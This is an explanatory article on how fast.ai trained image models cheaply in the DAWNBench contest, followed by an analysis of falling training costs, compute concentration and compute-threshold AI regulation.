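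The method did not work nearly as well on ImageNet. Smith and Topin's ResNet-50 reached only 67.6% top-1 accuracy (the share of images for which the model's first guess is correct) in 20 epochs. This beat their ordinary training run but fell well short of the roughly 76% needed for DAWNBench's target. Howard's team also failed to reach the target with very high learning rates. Amazon's engineers later credited the three-hour ImageNet result partly to super-convergence, but Howard attributed it to other techniques.

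### Smaller images, half precision and wider layers

For ImageNet, fast.ai used progressive resizing, which starts training on small images and moves to larger ones. A network can learn the general look of a dog from a small picture and needs fine detail only later, to tell breeds apart. fast.ai began with images of 128 by 128 pixels instead of the usual 224 by 224 and finished with 288 by 288.

The same network can process all three sizes because its convolutional layers apply one small grid of weights at every position in the image. A larger image has more positions but needs no extra weights. A pooling layer then averages over the positions, so that the last layer always receives a list of the same length. The amount of computation is roughly proportional to the number of pixels:

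- 128 × 128 = 16,384 pixels, about a third of the usual number
- 224 × 224 = 50,176 pixels
- 288 × 288 = 82,944 pixels, about 1.65 times the usual number

Measured speeds fit this estimate fairly well. *ImageNet in 18 minutes for the masses*, slides by Yaroslav Bulatov of the Pentagon unit, gives 17,000, 5,800 and 3,300 images per second for the three sizes. Howard also believed that varying the sizes reduced overfitting, but his post reports no experiment that separates this effect from the gain in speed. Earlier researchers had used similar methods to generate or sharpen images, but Howard knew of no one who had used them for classification.

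Half-precision arithmetic stores each number in 16 bits instead of 32. This reduces the data that a GPU has to move, and V100s have circuits called tensor cores that multiply 16-bit numbers very quickly. But 16-bit numbers are less precise, so small updates can be lost to rounding. The next 16-bit number above 1 is about 1.001, so if a weight is 1 and an update adds 0.0001, the result rounds back to 1. Programs therefore keep a 32-bit copy of the weights for the updates. They also multiply the loss by a large factor so that small gradients do not round to zero, then divide the gradients by the same factor. Andrew Shaw, another member of the team, adapted NVIDIA's example code so that users of fast.ai's software could turn all this on with one command.

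The record CIFAR-10 time also depended on the width of the network. The dataset's images are so small that eight GPUs had too little work in each batch, and settings that worked on one GPU often made the gradients grow out of control on eight. fast.ai switched to a 34-layer ResNet with wider layers, which gave the GPUs more work, and Brett Koonce found settings that trained it to 94% accuracy in under three minutes. Even so, eight GPUs were only 2.3 times as fast as one.

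Coleman and colleagues tested how much the techniques contributed to the one-GPU entry. With half precision, large batches and the cyclical learning rate together, training was 3.14 times as fast as it was for a similar network on an older GPU without them. Overall, training time fell by a factor of 22, from 2 hours 31 minutes to 6 minutes 45 seconds. The starting entry used a 164-layer network on that older type of GPU, so much of the remaining factor of seven probably came from choosing a better network.

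### The 18-minute run

After the contest, people asked Howard whether several rented machines could beat Google's Pod. He and Shaw joined Bulatov, and in August they trained a ResNet-50 to the ImageNet target in 18 minutes on 16 Amazon machines with a total of 128 V100 GPUs. In *Now anyone can train Imagenet in 18 minutes* (2018), Howard put the cost at around $40.

In this kind of training, every GPU holds a copy of the network and computes gradients for its own share of the batch. The GPUs then exchange and average their gradients, and all make the same update. According to Bulatov's slides, computation took 320 milliseconds per step and the exchange took 40. The team used larger batches in some of the middle epochs, which made better use of the GPUs' memory and reduced the time lost to communication between machines.

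Another gain came from changing how images were prepared for testing. Most ImageNet photographs are rectangular, but researchers usually cropped out the central square before a model classified them, which can cut off part of the object. Shaw changed the software to use the whole rectangle, which cut the time to reach 93% accuracy by 23%. The same weights scored higher on the validation images, so training could stop sooner even though the network learned no faster. The improvement is useful to anyone who classifies whole photographs, but other teams could have raised their scores in the same way without changing how they trained.

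The team also borrowed a technique from the Chinese company Tencent. Weight decay, commonly used to reduce overfitting, pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each update. Batch normalisation rescales a layer's outputs to a standard average and spread, then applies a scale and a shift that the network learns. In *Highly Scalable Deep Learning Training System with Mixed-Precision*, Jia, Song and colleagues (2018) stopped applying weight decay to these scales and shifts, and to the layers' other constant terms. These make up only 0.02% of the adjustable numbers in AlexNet, an older image network, so they add little risk of overfitting, and exempting them raised accuracy from 55.8% to 57.1%. Howard's team saved about two epochs this way. PyTorch, the library that fast.ai built on, later published a ResNet-50 training recipe that also omits weight decay on normalisation layers and uses smaller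 images for training than for testing.

The cloud company Lambda reran the August code on one machine with eight GPUs of a different type. Lambda's *Reproduce Fast.ai/DIUx imagenet18 with a Titan RTX server* gives the time and accuracy after each epoch, which show how the schedule works:

| Image size | Epochs | Minutes per epoch | Top-5 accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 × 128 | 13 | 2.4 | 81.9% |
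| 224 × 224 | 12 | 6.9 | 91.5% |
| 288 × 288 | 2 | 14.1 | 93.02% |

Nearly half of the epochs took 22% of the time. Accuracy rose by 1.5 points in the first epoch at the largest image size. The code also switched to rectangular validation images in that epoch, so the rerun cannot show how much each change contributed. The final model passed the 93% target by nine images out of 50,000.

### What 16 machines bought

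In April, fast.ai's single machine used 8 × 2.96 = 23.7 GPU-hours. The August cluster used 128 × 0.302 = 38.6. With 16 times as many GPUs, it was 9.8 times as fast. At on-demand prices, the cluster run cost $118.07, and Howard's figure of $40 again reflects spot prices. The team also submitted runs on four and eight machines, which appear in the full table from Stanford DAWN:

| Run | V100s | Time | GPU-hours | On-demand cost |
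|---|---|---|---|---|
| April, 1 machine | 8 | 2h 57m 28s | 23.7 | $72.40 |
| September, 4 machines | 32 | 29m 43s | 15.8 | $48.48 |
| September, 8 machines | 64 | 18m 53s | 20.1 | $61.63 |
| September, 16 machines | 128 | 18m 06s | 38.6 | $118.07 |

The 16-machine run is the August one, which entered the table in September. The four-machine run was six times as fast as the April run and cost a third less, which shows how much the training recipe had improved. It also took a minute less than Google's half Pod. Going from eight machines to sixteen saved only 47 seconds and nearly doubled the cost. This comparison is not exact, because the smaller runs used a newer version of PyTorch and may have had a better recipe, but diminishing returns are normal. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) reports that a ResNet-50 needed about 64 epochs with batches of 4,000 images,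 but could need more than 80 with batches of 16,000. The 16-machine run, which took 18 minutes, used batches of up to 24,000.

Howard wrote that the run was 40% faster than Google's, with the same number of processors. But in *A small team of student AI coders beats Google’s machine-learning code* (2018), an *MIT Technology Review* article, he acknowledged that the difference in hardware makes the comparison tricky. fast.ai's 18 minutes was a record for training on ImageNet with machines that the public could rent. Jia and colleagues had already trained a ResNet-50 in 6.6 minutes, but they used 2,048 GPUs of an older type, for a total of about 225 GPU-hours.

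### What the contest could not show

The $40 and $118 figures exclude the cost of finding the recipe. Bulatov's slides mention $100,000 of Amazon credits spent on tuning by trial and error, enough for 2,500 runs at $40 each, and weeks of calls about Amazon's limits on the account. Once the team had released its code, other people could repeat the run without paying for the tuning, but only for ImageNet, because the schedule was specific to that dataset, according to the slides.

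A team needed only one successful run to enter, so a lucky run could win. Coleman and colleagues therefore reran the leading April entries. The time to reach the target varied little, with a standard deviation of at most 5.3% of the average, but some entries often missed the target. On CIFAR-10, fast.ai's eight-GPU entry reached 94% accuracy in 5 of 10 runs, its one-GPU entry in 7 and Johnson's in 9. On ImageNet, fast.ai's entry succeeded in 4 of 5 runs, while the three rerun Google entries succeeded every time.

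A team that repeats a run until it succeeds spends, on average, roughly the cost of one run divided by the success rate. This gives $0.26 / 0.7 = $0.37 for fast.ai's cheapest CIFAR-10 entry and $0.29 / 0.9 = $0.32 for Johnson's, which would make Johnson's cheaper. Ten runs are too few to confirm such a small difference. The larger improvement over the starting entry is not in doubt, since that entry took two and a half hours and even two attempts at the record run take under six minutes.

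Teams could also have tuned their settings to the particular images used to judge the results. To check, Coleman and colleagues collected 2,864 new photographs from Flickr. fast.ai's ImageNet model had a top-5 accuracy of 91.9% on them, almost the same as the 92.2% of a standard ResNet-50 not optimised for speed. When they retrained only the last layer for new tasks, fast.ai's model did about as well as the standard one on cats and dogs and on butterflies, and about two points worse on 200 species of birds. Fast training had therefore made the model only slightly less useful in general, at least for ordinary photographs.

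In the same analysis, Coleman and colleagues found that the entries left most of the hardware's capacity unused. Some ran at a tenth of their GPUs' maximum speed, and the researchers suspected that entries on V100s did not fully use the tensor cores. Google's ResNet-50 used 45% of its TPU's capacity.

Later entries were much faster and cheaper. In May 2019, Huawei trained a ResNet-50 to the same ImageNet target in 2 minutes 43 seconds, and in March 2020 Alibaba took 2 minutes 38 seconds. Both used 128 V100s, the same number as the 18-minute run, which took nearly seven times as long as Alibaba's. Huawei's machines were connected by a faster network than Amazon had offered in 2018, but network speed cannot explain another Alibaba entry, which took under 22 minutes on a single machine and cost $7.43. On CIFAR-10, David Page of the company Myrtle needed 79 seconds on one V100, according to Lambda's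 *ResNet9*. The record on eight V100s was 10 seconds by the end of 2019, and the lowest cost fell to $0.02.

According to Stanford DAWN's *DAWNBench* page, the contest stopped taking submissions on 27 March 2020 in favour of MLPerf, a benchmark that the Stanford group had helped create with Google, Intel, NVIDIA and others. MLPerf kept time-to-accuracy but addressed a weakness of DAWNBench, which let teams change the network, training method, software and hardware all at once, so a faster time did not show which of these was better. Mattson and colleagues write that in MLPerf's "Closed" division, every team must train the same model with equivalent settings. This makes hardware easier to compare, but leaves little room for the kind of changes to the network and images that had let fast.ai compete with Google.

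## Whether cheap training spreads AI capability, from 2018 to 2026

In July 2018, Jia and colleagues at Tencent reported training a model on ImageNet in 6.6 minutes with 2,048 GPUs. The result started an argument about who can do important AI research. Each batch held about 64,000 images, leaving only about 20 weight updates per epoch. To learn from so few updates, the team used LARS, which sets a separate learning rate for each layer.

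In a 2018 issue of his newsletter, *Import AI 106*, Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, compared computers to telescopes, because researchers with bigger ones can see farther. Deep learning researchers work by trial and error, and more computing power lets them run experiments faster and on a larger scale. Clark feared that research would split into "low compute" and "high compute" environments, and that universities would fall further behind companies. He also discussed a Google system that designs neural networks automatically, and predicted a "rich get richer" effect because people with bigger computers could use such systems to find better designs.

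Howard replied four days later, in the post that announced the 18-minute run. He quoted Clark's claim that "advantages accrue to people with big computers" and answered that it had "never been true" that big compute was needed. As evidence, he listed ideas developed without large machines, including dropout, batch normalisation, the Adam update rule and the LSTM. He added that anyone could now rent a large cluster by the hour, and that millions of people around the world would have more good ideas than a small group of similar people in a few cities. In April, Howard had worried that easy access to machines was stifling creativity at Google and OpenAI, and that people without it were giving up on research they could have done.

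The argument mixes three claims:

- Good ideas need little compute.
- A fixed level of ability gets cheaper over time.
- Small groups can match the leaders.

Howard's list supports the claim about ideas, and his 18-minute training run supports the claim about cost. Clark mainly worried that small groups could not keep up, and the evidence since 2018 mostly supports him.

### Where good ideas come from

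ULMFiT, which Howard first tried on one gaming GPU, belongs on his list. So does Muon, an optimiser (a rule for turning gradients into weight updates) that came out of the NanoGPT speedrun. This contest, which began in 2024, applies DAWNBench's time-to-accuracy measure to language models. Entrants train a small model to a fixed loss on web text as fast as they can, using one machine with eight H100s, a later NVIDIA data-centre GPU. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, Muon was later used to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models.

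But experiments on a small computer may not reveal which ideas matter most on a large one. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published a rule for dividing a growing compute budget between a larger model and more training data. It gave too little to data, and DeepMind researchers corrected it only in 2022, with what became known as Chinchilla scaling. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests that the correction took so long because the mistake did little harm until training runs became huge, and because finding it took a series of very large runs.

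Even small improvements can take a lot of compute to find. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), AI agents spent two weeks on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of time. They used about 14,000 GPU-hours on about 10,000 runs and cut the human record by 2%, from 2,990 steps to 2,930. At $3 per GPU-hour, the search would have cost about $42,000.

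AI agents also differ in how well they do this work. In Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, which compared 18 AI models on the same task, Anthropic's Fable 5 reduced training to 2,726 steps, its Opus 5 to 2,920 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 to 2,930. Fable 5 ran for 8.7 days and the other two for about three or four, but it was already ahead after 24 hours. This resembles the "rich get richer" effect that Clark predicted. If AI systems do more of the research, whoever can train or afford the strongest ones may be first to find even the ideas that are cheap to test.

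### How much cheaper a fixed result has become

The claim that a fixed level of ability gets cheaper has strong support. These measurements cover different things (dollars, arithmetic operations and time), but all of them fell a long way:

| Fixed result | Earlier | Later | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet | About $1,100 (2017) | $7.43 (2020) | About 150 times |
| AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet | AlexNet's operations (2012) | EfficientNet's operations (2019) | 44 times |
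| 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, one GPU | 6m 45s (2018) | 3.29s (2024) | 123 times |
| GPT-2's score on a set of tests | About $43,000 (2019) | About $48 (2026) | About 900 times |
| NanoGPT speedrun's target loss | 45m (2024) | 81.2s (2026) | 33 times |

The ImageNet prices come from *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report*, which took them from DAWNBench. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) used a different starting entry, which cost $2,323, and an end point of $12.60, a 184-fold reduction. fast.ai's cheapest official run cost $48.48, about a twenty-third of the AI Index's starting price and 6.5 times its final price.

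Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI, wanted to separate better algorithms from cheaper hardware. They counted the operations needed to match AlexNet, the network that started the boom in deep learning in 2012:

operations = operations per image × images per epoch × epochs

EfficientNet needed half as many operations per epoch as AlexNet and about 1/22 as many epochs, which reduced the training compute by a factor of 44. The required compute halved about every 16 months. However, AlexNet was almost as accurate after 62 epochs as after the full 90, and counting only those 62 would reduce the factor to 30.

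Hernandez and Brown found that better networks had cut the operations needed to reach a ResNet-50's accuracy, which is close to DAWNBench's target, by only a factor of 10 in four years. Much of the contest's 184-fold saving therefore probably came from newer chips, lower cloud prices and fuller use of the hardware. Half-precision arithmetic, one of fast.ai's main techniques, lowers the cost of each operation without reducing the number of operations.

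In *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*, Jordan (2024) used an A100, a newer GPU than fast.ai's V100, so the hardware explains part of the gain. Even at $5 an hour, his run would cost less than half a cent. But reaching 96% accuracy instead of 94% took 20 times as many operations.

For language models, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has tracked the cost of matching GPT-2. In a January 2026 post quoted by Willison (2026), he calculated that training GPT-2 had cost OpenAI about $43,000, for 168 hours on 32 TPUs at $8 an hour each. His own program beat GPT-2's combined score on 22 tests after 3.04 hours on eight H100s, for about $73. By early March, the record on the leaderboard in Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025) was 2.02 hours, which costs $48, or about $15 at the spot price. RepoPilot, an automated guide to software projects, lists a record of 1.65 hours from later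 that month. At the regular hourly price, that run would cost about $40, the same amount Howard said his ImageNet run cost in 2018.

Byrnes offers a rough breakdown of the reduction from $43,000 to $73:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning algorithms) × 2.5 (fuller use of the hardware) × 8 (better data) = 600

He says he has never trained a language model, so the individual factors are only educated guesses. Still, data clearly matters. A later change of dataset helped cut Karpathy's record from 2.76 hours to 2.02. GPT-2 learned from web pages linked on Reddit, while Karpathy's model learned from selected educational text, which is good preparation for tests of knowledge and reasoning. Some of the 600-fold reduction may therefore apply only to abilities like those in the tests.

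The NanoGPT speedrun removes this complication by keeping the data fixed. METR counted 77 records by 36 contributors up to March 2026. In May, *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) reported the 81.2-second record, set by three students as part of a Yale course. At Karpathy's hourly price, the cost of a run fell from $18 to 54 cents. METR attributes a 6.7-fold speedup to ideas that contributors took directly from papers or software libraries, 3-fold to ideas they adapted and 1.6-fold to ideas they invented. In 2018, fast.ai had similarly combined Smith's learning rates, NVIDIA's half-precision code and Tencent's weight-decay trick.

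Gundlach (2026), in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, estimates that algorithms for models of this size became about 1.6 times as efficient each year, with the data held constant. The cost of matching GPT-2, which also reflects better data and cheaper hardware, fell by a factor of about 2.5 each year. None of these figures includes the cost of developing the training recipe.

### Why the leaders stay ahead

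Cheaper training also helps the people who already have the most compute. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe this with a simple model:

operations = *h*(dollars)

performance = *a*(operations) = *a*(*h*(dollars))

Here *h* stands for the hardware that money can buy and *a* for the quality of the algorithms. When either improves, a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it (the access effect), and a given budget buys better performance (the performance effect).

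Suppose a university can spend $100,000 on a training run and a company $100 million, and training becomes ten times as efficient. The university can now train a model that used to cost $1 million, and the company can train one that would have cost $1 billion, which perhaps nobody has done before. The university can now match older models, but the company can still spend 1,000 times as much.

This gap matters more for some tasks than for others. Pilz and colleagues note that programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s. Once the leaders are near such a ceiling, extra compute gains them little and others catch up. DAWNBench had an artificial ceiling, because models earned no extra credit for exceeding 93% accuracy on ImageNet. fast.ai could therefore beat Google's time without a more capable model. This design meant that the contest measured the access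 effect but could not measure the performance effect.

Pilz and colleagues first assume that budgets stay constant, then drop the assumption because the leaders have increased their spending much faster than others. Hernandez and Brown report that between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs grew by a factor of 300,000, while image-recognition algorithms became 25 times as efficient. Together, these gains gave the largest runs 7.5 million times as much effective compute, while a group that used the same number of operations throughout gained only the factor of 25. Hernandez and Brown call their combined estimate speculative, but even a large error in the factor of 25 would not close the gap, since both groups benefit from it.

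Spending on language models shows the same pattern. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), a study involving the research group Epoch AI, puts the hardware and energy for GPT-4's final training run at $40 million, about 900 times the $43,000 for GPT-2, although the two estimates use different methods. By the time GPT-2's level of ability had become about 900 times cheaper to train, OpenAI had moved on to GPT-4. Talking to Karpathy's $48 model is, according to its documentation, "a bit like talking to a kindergartener". The study also cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in 2024 that leading developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single training run that year.

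The simple model also assumes that a better algorithm helps everyone by the same factor. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). An earlier estimate was that language-model algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Using small experiments and a survey of other research, they could account for less than a factor of 100.

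Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and compared how much compute each needed to reach the same loss. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer at an easy target and 29 times as much at a harder one. Extrapolating this trend to the compute of leading models in 2023, they estimate that the move from LSTMs to the transformers of the time improved efficiency by a factor of about 350. With Chinchilla scaling and smaller improvements included, the estimated total gain is a factor of 3,360. For very small training runs, of 10^16 operations, they estimate a gain of only about 20, less than the gain from better hardware over a similar period.

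This helps to explain how Howard could do so well with an LSTM in 2018. ULMFiT had 24 million weights, close to the largest LSTMs in these experiments, which had about 20 million, and at that size the transformer's advantage was still fairly modest. The comparison is loose, since those LSTMs had one layer and trained on much more varied text. The figure for 2023 is less certain than the measurements because it extends a trend from small models to runs that used vastly more compute, so a small error in the slope would change it a lot. The direct measurements still show the advantage growing with scale, which favours developers with large budgets.

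Small groups can also use large models that others have trained, either through a paid service or by downloading the weights if the developer has released them, as fast.ai did with ULMFiT in 2018 and Meta did with Llama 2 in 2023. Releasing weights spreads an ability at once, while cheaper training may take years to do so. But whoever could afford the training still decides what to release.

Groups might also pool their machines. Clark later wrote about INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect's attempt to train a 10-billion-parameter model on computers in different places. He thought success would show that loose alliances could challenge single companies. That would weaken his 2018 argument, but only if the alliances could gather enough machines to keep up with the companies' growing budgets.

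### What follows for regulation

Some proposed rules for AI apply only to models trained with more than a fixed number of operations. Efficiency gains weaken such rules over time. Take a limit of 10^25 operations, which GPT-4 was the first model to pass, according to Pilz and colleagues. If algorithms become 1.6 times as efficient each year, then after four years a developer could match a model at the limit with

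10^25 / 1.6^4 ≈ 1.5 × 10^24 operations

and the rule would no longer apply. A government could keep lowering the limit, but it would then have to supervise more and more small groups. A fixed limit does continue to cover the newest and most capable general models as long as the leaders keep using more compute. It can miss specialised ones. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 operations, and they expect similar tools to matter for the design of biological weapons.

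Howard has since argued that governments should regulate the uses of AI but not the development of models, because controls on development would concentrate power in a few companies and governments. The 2018 results support one step of this argument. Once an ability is cheap to reproduce and the recipe is public, controls on training have to cover very many people. But the results do not show that governments would fail to control the largest training runs, which only a few organisations can afford. Howard's warning about concentrated power is also easier to defend if Clark was right about big computers, because limits on the largest runs would take little away from small groups if they could match the leaders with little compute.

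Pilz and colleagues start from the same fall in costs but reach a different conclusion. They expect most dangerous abilities to appear first in the largest developers' models and spread later. Governments could require those developers to test their models and share the findings, then use the time before the abilities spread to prepare defences, such as software that finds security flaws before attackers do, or checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Releasing a model's weights would end this period immediately. Pilz and colleagues think governments may have to restrict models whose abilities favour attackers even against better-equipped defenders.

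fast.ai's work is good evidence that abilities spread, since a small team on rented machines took only four months to beat Google's time. It is poor evidence of how long the spread of a dangerous ability would take. The network, the images and many of the techniques were already public, and the team knew exactly what accuracy it had to reach. Developers of leading models now publish much less. As Pilz and colleagues note, OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing of the kind about GPT-4.
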